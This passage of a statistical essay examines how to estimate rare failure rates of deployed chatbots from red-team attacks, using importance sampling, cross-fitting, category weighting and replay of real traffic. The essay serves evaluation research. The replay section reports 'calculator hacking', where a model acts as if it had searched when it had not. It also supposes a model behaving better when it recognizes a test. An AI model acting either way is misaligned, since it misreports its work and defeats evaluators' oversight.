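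The cancellation happens only if prompts recur. If every prompt is unique, counting how often a held-out prompt appears in the other parts of the data gives it a probability of zero and an infinite weight. Counting in the same data gives each prompt a probability of 1/n, which produces the tiny lower bound. Any useful estimate between these extremes comes from the language model generalizing from other prompts, and its accuracy depends on how well the model fits unseen text.

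Cross-fitting does not remove that misfit either. It makes the formula for the bias factor apply to each part separately, with a q̂ that is independent of the attacks in that part. The methods that made cross-fitting popular also use estimators designed so that small errors in the fitted probabilities mostly cancel. Plain importance weights lack this property. *Nonparametric inverse probability weighted estimators based on the highly adaptive lasso* (2020) applies cross-fitting to plain weights, but under conditions that make the fitted probabilities converge to the true ones. It presents cross-fitting mainly as an improvement for finite samples.

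### Choosing between the two

Fitting and weighting with the same data is defensible for quantities that recur many times. Suppose the organizers assign three sets of instructions at random with probability 1/3 each, but 40% of the attacks come from people who received the first set. The analyst should use 40% in the mixture, even though the intended probability of 1/3 is known. The same applies to each participant's share of the attacks when q describes the people who took part. There are few such shares to estimate and thousands of attacks to estimate them from, so the conditions behind the estimated-density results plausibly hold.

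For the wording of the attacks, cross-fitting is the better default, because a language model can memorize individual prompts. The two can be combined:

q̂(x) = Σ (observed share of instructions i) × q̂(x | i)

where the shares come from all the attacks and each conditional probability comes from a model that did not train on x. If the conditional probabilities were exact, the estimate would be unbiased for any set of observed shares, provided that the resulting mixture covers the failures.

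The analyst must also decide which attacks to hold out of training. Suppose one participant used a template in 300 of the 38,961 attacks. If the data are split by person, the model that scores those 300 attacks was trained on none of them, so it gives the template far too little probability and the template's failures get far too much weight. If the data are split at random into ten parts, each of the ten models is trained on about 270 of them and can learn how common the template was. A random split therefore suits a density for the people who took part, provided that exact copies of a prompt reflect real repetition in the exercise. Splitting by person is still the right way to test whether the density extends to new recruits, but weights computed this way will tend to push the estimate up.

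Once the models are trained, computing the estimate both ways takes little extra work, and the difference shows how much memorization affects the result. If the same-data fit gives one failure in 10 million and the cross-fitted models give one in 10,000, the choice of training attacks has changed the estimate a thousandfold. The true frequency may lie outside this range, because both fits may miss the same failures and both use the same traffic model.

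## Estimates that depend less on the fitted human density

Same-data fitting and cross-fitting both divide by an estimate of how likely the human attackers were to write their prompts. An evaluator can avoid that estimate by having the fitted model write new prompts, by weighting broad categories instead of exact wording, by estimating p/q without modeling either density, or by replaying real conversations. Each of these methods relies on its own assumption instead.

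### Letting the fitted model write the prompts

In this version, the evaluator draws new prompts from q̂ at temperature 1 with every token allowed, runs the tested model on them, and weights each failure by p(x)/q̂(x). The prompts now come from q̂ itself, so it cancels exactly:

E[F̂] = Σ q̂(x) · f(x) p(x)/q̂(x) = F

The human distribution q appears nowhere in this equation. A poor fit to the attackers therefore can't bias the estimate, but it can make it noisier. With one graded response per prompt, the average square of a single term is

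Σ q̂(x) f(x) (p(x)/q̂(x))² = F · W, where W = Σ φ(x) p(x)/q̂(x)

As before, φ is the distribution of deployment failures over prompts, so W is the average importance weight of those failures. The variance of the estimate is (FW − F²)/n. Divided by F², it is (W/F − 1)/n.

In the three-prompt example, the fitted probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 doubled the estimate when people had written the prompts. If the model writes 1,000 prompts with those probabilities, the estimate averages the correct 0.2%, with a standard error of 8.1% of the true value. Sampling from the true q would have given a standard error of 7.0%, so the misfit increases it only slightly.

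A worse fit increases the standard error when the prompts are generated. Suppose q̂ gives C a probability of 0.001 and B a probability of 0.5. With human prompts, the expected estimate was about 30%. With generated prompts, it is still 0.2%, but the standard error rises to 50% of that value. In 37% of runs, the model never generates C, and the estimate is then about 0.1%. So if q̂ underestimates the probability of a jailbreak, the estimate is too high with human prompts and usually too low with generated prompts.

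The numerator still needs a traffic model, and errors in p̂ still bias the estimate.

### Defensive mixtures

The evaluator can limit the weights by drawing a share δ of the prompts from the deployment distribution and the rest from q̂. The combined density is

r(x) = (1 − δ) q̂(x) + δ p(x)

Since r(x) is at least δ p(x), the weight p(x)/r(x) can't exceed 1/δ. With δ = 0.1, no failure gets a weight above 10. The evaluator has to divide by r for every prompt, whichever of the two distributions produced it. The ordinary prompts should come from p̂ rather than real traffic, because otherwise the calculated density is not exactly the one that produced the sample.

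If q̂ gave C a probability of one in a million, C's weight would be 1,000, and the standard error with 1,000 prompts would be about 1,600% of the true value. A mixture with δ = 0.1 lowers the weight to just under 10 and the standard error to about 160%, which is still worse than the 71% from 1,000 ordinary prompts. The mixture limits the error from a bad q̂, but it still relies on its ordinary prompts to find C.

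Kim and colleagues mixed their learned distribution with the original one, using shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. On the mathematics template with the largest saving, the reduction in model runs was 156-fold at a share of 0.1, 85-fold at 0.3 and 83-fold at 0.5. On most other templates, the share made little difference.

*Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* gives a general limit on the average absolute error for samples drawn from a learned density:

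average error ≤ (‖f‖/√n) · (1 + (4nM)^(1/3))^(3/2)

M is the expected total absolute difference between the learned density and p, and ‖f‖ is √F for yes-or-no grades. Attackers and ordinary users write very different prompts, so M would be close to its maximum of 2 for a density fitted to attackers' prompts. As n grows, the bound approaches 2√(2F). For a failure frequency of one in 100,000, this is nearly 900 times the frequency, so the bound gives no useful assurance.

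The paper also allows M to measure the distance from another reference distribution, such as q, if ‖f‖ changes to match. For 1,000 prompts from the fit of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the limit is then about 3.5 times F, although the actual standard error is only 8%. (The theorems are about continuous variables, so their use for text is an analogy.)

Without a defensive mixture, no error guarantee that shrinks like 1/√n holds for every target distribution. The paper proves this by constructing, for each sample size, a target on which the error stays above a fixed level. A mixture restores the 1/√n rate under certain conditions. Its variance bound has one term proportional to 1/δ and another proportional to δ/(1 − δ), so the best share δ is neither very small nor very large, and should shrink as the fit improves. The paper uses a fixed heavy-tailed density as the safeguard, rather than p.

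### Rare-event studies with exact weights

Several recent studies show how well importance sampling works when the probabilities are exact. Some sample inputs, which is necessary for estimating F, but they can calculate both probabilities in the weight exactly only if p has a formula, and the distribution of user traffic has none. Others fix one prompt and sample the model's outputs, which estimates f(x) for that prompt only. These studies can calculate both probabilities exactly because both come from models the researchers run.

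Kim and colleagues sampled inputs, and their savings depended on how strongly failures clustered on particular inputs. The saving was 156-fold when the model's answer was the majority vote of 16 attempts. With a majority vote of four attempts, the saving on the same template was only 1.06-fold because more of the errors were random. A chatbot usually gives one answer without a vote, so savings for chatbots may be small too.

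Wu and Hilton also sampled inputs, to estimate how often random text would make a chosen token the top prediction of small language models with up to four layers. The true probabilities were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. With about 65,000 model runs per estimate, importance sampling beat methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity. But importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the rare output, and Wu and Hilton expect it to return zero when those inputs are hard to find.

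Among the output studies, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* steers a model toward harmful answers and mixes the steered model, token by token, with the original. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) starts from models fine-tuned to write secure code. It reverses the change made by fine-tuning until insecure code becomes common, then weights the results.

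At the setting their method selected, all 35 of their importance-sampling estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts. They then pushed the reversal further, in a single run with 1,024 samples per case. At one of these settings, the median error was 1.33-fold, but one estimate was 283 times too low. At a milder setting, a single output had supplied 99.1% of the estimate for the same case, and that output did not appear in the new sample.

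Longer programs caused similar misses even without the deliberate push. On one task, the failures in the amplified sample included none of the failing programs from the direct count. Two importance-sampling estimates were 1.3% and 1.6% of the direct count, and neither 95% interval went above 3%. Reichherzer and colleagues got closer by extrapolating the trend in the failure rate instead of weighting, but this method overestimated the rate fivefold for an earlier version of the model on the same task.

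An evaluator can't detect such a miss from the sample alone. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* warns that the weights in a finite batch can look stable even when the batch is missing important kinds of failure. Its method retrains the model to produce the rare event, and for events rarer than one in ten million it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. But with 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error for these events averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16.

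These studies use sampling distributions built to cover the failures they measure. A density fitted to human attackers is meant to imitate their prompts, so it will probably miss more of the failures that ordinary users cause.

### Weighting categories instead of strings

An evaluator can also avoid the probability of exact wording by sorting prompts into categories. The share of each category in traffic is easy to estimate by labeling a sample. The evaluator multiplies this share by the model's failure rate on the attackers' prompts in that category, then adds up the results:

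F̂ = Σ (traffic share of category k) × (failure rate on attackers' prompts in k)

This estimate doesn't need a density from a language model. It assumes that, within each category, attackers' prompts cause failures as often as ordinary users' prompts do. Attackers choose prompts they expect to work, so the assumption will often be false.

Suppose role-play makes up 1% of deployment prompts and the model fails on 10% of the attackers' role-play prompts. The estimated contribution to the failure frequency is 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. If the model fails on only 0.1% of ordinary role-play prompts, the true contribution is 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. The estimate is 100 times too high, even though the share of role-play is correct.

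Smaller categories can help. For example, nearly all the attackers' role-play prompts might ask the model to play a character without rules, and the model might fail on 10% of these. If 0.9% of users' role-play prompts ask for the same thing and the model fails on 0.01% of the rest, treating the two kinds separately gives the correct total. But the evaluator has to know which distinction matters, and each further split leaves fewer prompts in each category. If every prompt has its own category, the method becomes ordinary importance sampling again, with all the difficulties of estimating p and q.

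A safer way to use categories is to choose them from the attacks but draw the test prompts from ordinary traffic. In the example, 10,000 randomly chosen user prompts would include about 100 role-play prompts and produce 0.1 role-play failures on average. Testing 10,000 role-play prompts from ordinary traffic would produce about 10 failures. Multiplying the failure rate on these prompts by role-play's 1% share of traffic gives an unbiased estimate of role-play's contribution to the overall failure rate. The classifier that sorts the traffic can make mistakes, as long as the evaluator also samples the prompts it puts in other categories.

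### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

A classifier that learns to tell human attacks from generated ones estimates q/q̂. If it learns from equal numbers of users' and attackers' prompts instead, it estimates the importance weight p/q directly. With D(x) as the probability it gives that a user wrote x, an ideal classifier has

D(x)/(1 − D(x)) = p(x)/q(x)

In the three-prompt example, the ideal D for C is 0.0033, which gives the correct weight of 0.0033. Features that are equally common in both groups, such as ordinary grammar, do not affect the ratio, so the classifier does not need to model them.

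The method assumes that the classifier D is accurate on the attacks that cause failures, but the training data often contain the least evidence about them. Suppose one type of attack makes up 1% of red-teaming prompts and one in a million user messages, so its correct weight is 0.0001. A training set with 10,000 prompts from each group would contain about 100 examples from attackers and almost certainly none from users. A classifier that gave these examples a weight of 0.001 would have a total training loss only about 0.09 nats higher than one that gave the correct weight, but its estimate of their contribution to the failure rate would be ten times too large. Distinguishing the two reliably takes millions of user messages, with a correction for the unequal group sizes.

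Irrelevant differences between the datasets can also ruin the estimate. If the attacks date from 2022 and the traffic from 2026, a classifier might separate them by the products they mention and give every attack a weight near zero. The evaluator could instead give the classifier summaries of the prompts that omit such details. This works if the model fails equally often on attackers' and users' prompts that have the same summary, which is the category assumption applied to finer and less visible categories.

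### Assigning tasks at random

Organizers who are still planning an exercise can make part of q known. They list tasks, choose a probability P(i) for each task i, assign tasks at random with those probabilities, and record each assignment. If p(i) is the share of deployment prompts that fall under task i, a failure on that task gets the weight p(i)/P(i).

With 20 equally likely tasks, each has a probability of 5%. Role-play, which makes up 1% of traffic, then gets a weight of 0.2, and a task that makes up 8% gets a weight of 1.6. Random assignment also prevents the team from skipping dull tasks or choosing easy ones too often.

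Red-teamers still choose the wording within a task, so recorded probabilities don't remove the hundredfold error in the role-play example. Organizers could ask red-teamers to write as ordinary users would, but the red-teamers would then find fewer failures. Organizers could also randomly assign half the people on each task to attack and half to write normally, which would measure how much the attack instructions raise the failure rate. That comparison works only for tasks where normal prompts produce enough failures to estimate a rate, and the increase may differ for rarer failures.

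We can know q exactly only if a program chooses the complete prompt. The program could draw with recorded probabilities from a pool of prompts that people wrote, but the result would describe failures on that pool. If the pool consists of real user messages, the result describes failures in deployment.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues follow this approach in OpenAI's deployment simulation. They take a random user turn from recent traffic, delete everything after it, and have the new model write the next reply. Automatic graders check the reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The estimated failure frequency is the share of replies that fail. The method samples from p without calculating the probability of any prompt, and it does not use q.

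The method assumes that the next model's users will write much like the last model's did, that the test setup behaves like the real product, and that the graders are accurate. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. It excluded business accounts, API traffic, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so its rates don't necessarily apply to them.

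The researchers fixed their final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the real rates. They compared the simulation with a method that starts from difficult prompts that earlier models had failed on. For each category, they fitted the relationship between three earlier models' failure rates on difficult prompts and their rates in traffic, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate in traffic. The table gives failures per 100,000 turns.

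| Category | Simulation | From difficult prompts | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 53.9 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Violence | 11.5 | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.9 | 6.6 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 12.0 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
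| Self-harm | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.7 |

The simulation was closer in six of the nine categories. The planned statistical test gave p = 0.047, but the researchers had corrected errors in the data after seeing the outcomes, so they don't count it as confirmation. Across three model releases, the simulation predicted the direction of change 12 times out of 13 for categories whose real rate changed by at least half, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts.

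Assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 was a stronger baseline. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was more useful where behavior had changed, doing better in 8 of the 11 categories where the failure rate changed by at least half.

Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", where a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2, a 21-fold error. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations, which removes any change in what users write. The large errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the test setup and the real product. With a perfect setup, the largest error would have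 been about 2.5-fold, so for these releases, last month's user messages were a good substitute for next month's.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and websites that may have changed. In a test on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, a second model simulated the results of the agent's tool calls. When it had access to the original session, the code, past tool results and other aids, another model mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, this happened 11.6% of the time.

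Replayed conversations also look less like tests. GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of conversations from standard test sets. If the attackers' prompts look like tests and ordinary prompts don't, category weighting could underestimate the failure rate of a model that behaves better when it recognizes a test.

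Outsiders can run the same simulation on WildChat. Across three models, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat, compared with 1.75-fold with recent OpenAI traffic. The WildChat simulation correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower failure rate in 63.9% of comparisons. In Sheahan and Carroll's related analysis of five models, 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11.

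### The rarest failures that replay can measure

One failure in 100,000 replayed conversations corresponds to a rate of one in 100,000, but Sheahan and Carroll calculate that the true rate must be about three in 100,000 for a 95% chance of seeing any failures. Increasing the sample size lowers the detectable rate slowly. A simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in 10 million.

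Skewing the sample toward likely failures, as Williams and colleagues suggest, can stretch the budget. Suppose a developer has a pool of N real conversations and selects conversation j for testing with probability πⱼ. The estimate is

F̂ = (1/N) Σ yⱼ/πⱼ

where the sum covers the tested conversations and yⱼ is the grade. The developer chooses every πⱼ, so the weights are exact and need no language-model density for either users or attackers.

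The developer could use human attacks to skew the sample toward likely failures. For example, they could train a classifier on successful attacks, run it over 10 million conversations, and test the 10,000 it flags plus 10,000 others chosen at random. If the pool contains 10 conversations on which the model always fails and the classifier flags 8 of them, the estimate will usually be 8 in 10 million. That is 20% too low, but the method needs only 20,000 model runs instead of 10 million.

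The estimate is unbiased because the random sample occasionally includes one of the two missed failures. This happens in about one run in 500, and that failure then counts 999 times, making the estimate about 100 times too high. Usually the sample of 10,000 conversations contains no failures, which is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about three in 10,000 in the unflagged traffic. The flagged failures give a good lower estimate of the frequency, but ruling out a much higher frequency takes a large random sample.

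### What human attacks still add

Replay can find only the failures that its conversations trigger. Old traffic contains no requests that exercise a tool only the new model has, and it can't contain a jailbreak that nobody had invented yet. A red team can test the tool and try new jailbreaks before release.

Such a discovery can matter even if it never appeared in past traffic, because traffic changes once users learn of it. Suppose a red-teamer finds a jailbreak that works half the time. If it spreads until one message in 10,000 uses it, it adds five failures per 100,000 messages. The red team can measure the 50% success rate, but how many messages will use the jailbreak is a forecast about users that can't be derived from a density fitted to the attacks.

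For failures that users already trigger, attacks are most useful as a guide to sampling. Evaluators can use them to train a prompt generator, define categories to oversample, or help a classifier pick conversations to replay. They can also use them to test graders, since a grader that misses a failure in a known attack will probably miss it in traffic too. In all these uses, misjudging how often people write each attack wastes some of the testing budget but doesn't bias the estimate, provided every part of the traffic has a known, nonzero chance of entering the final sample.
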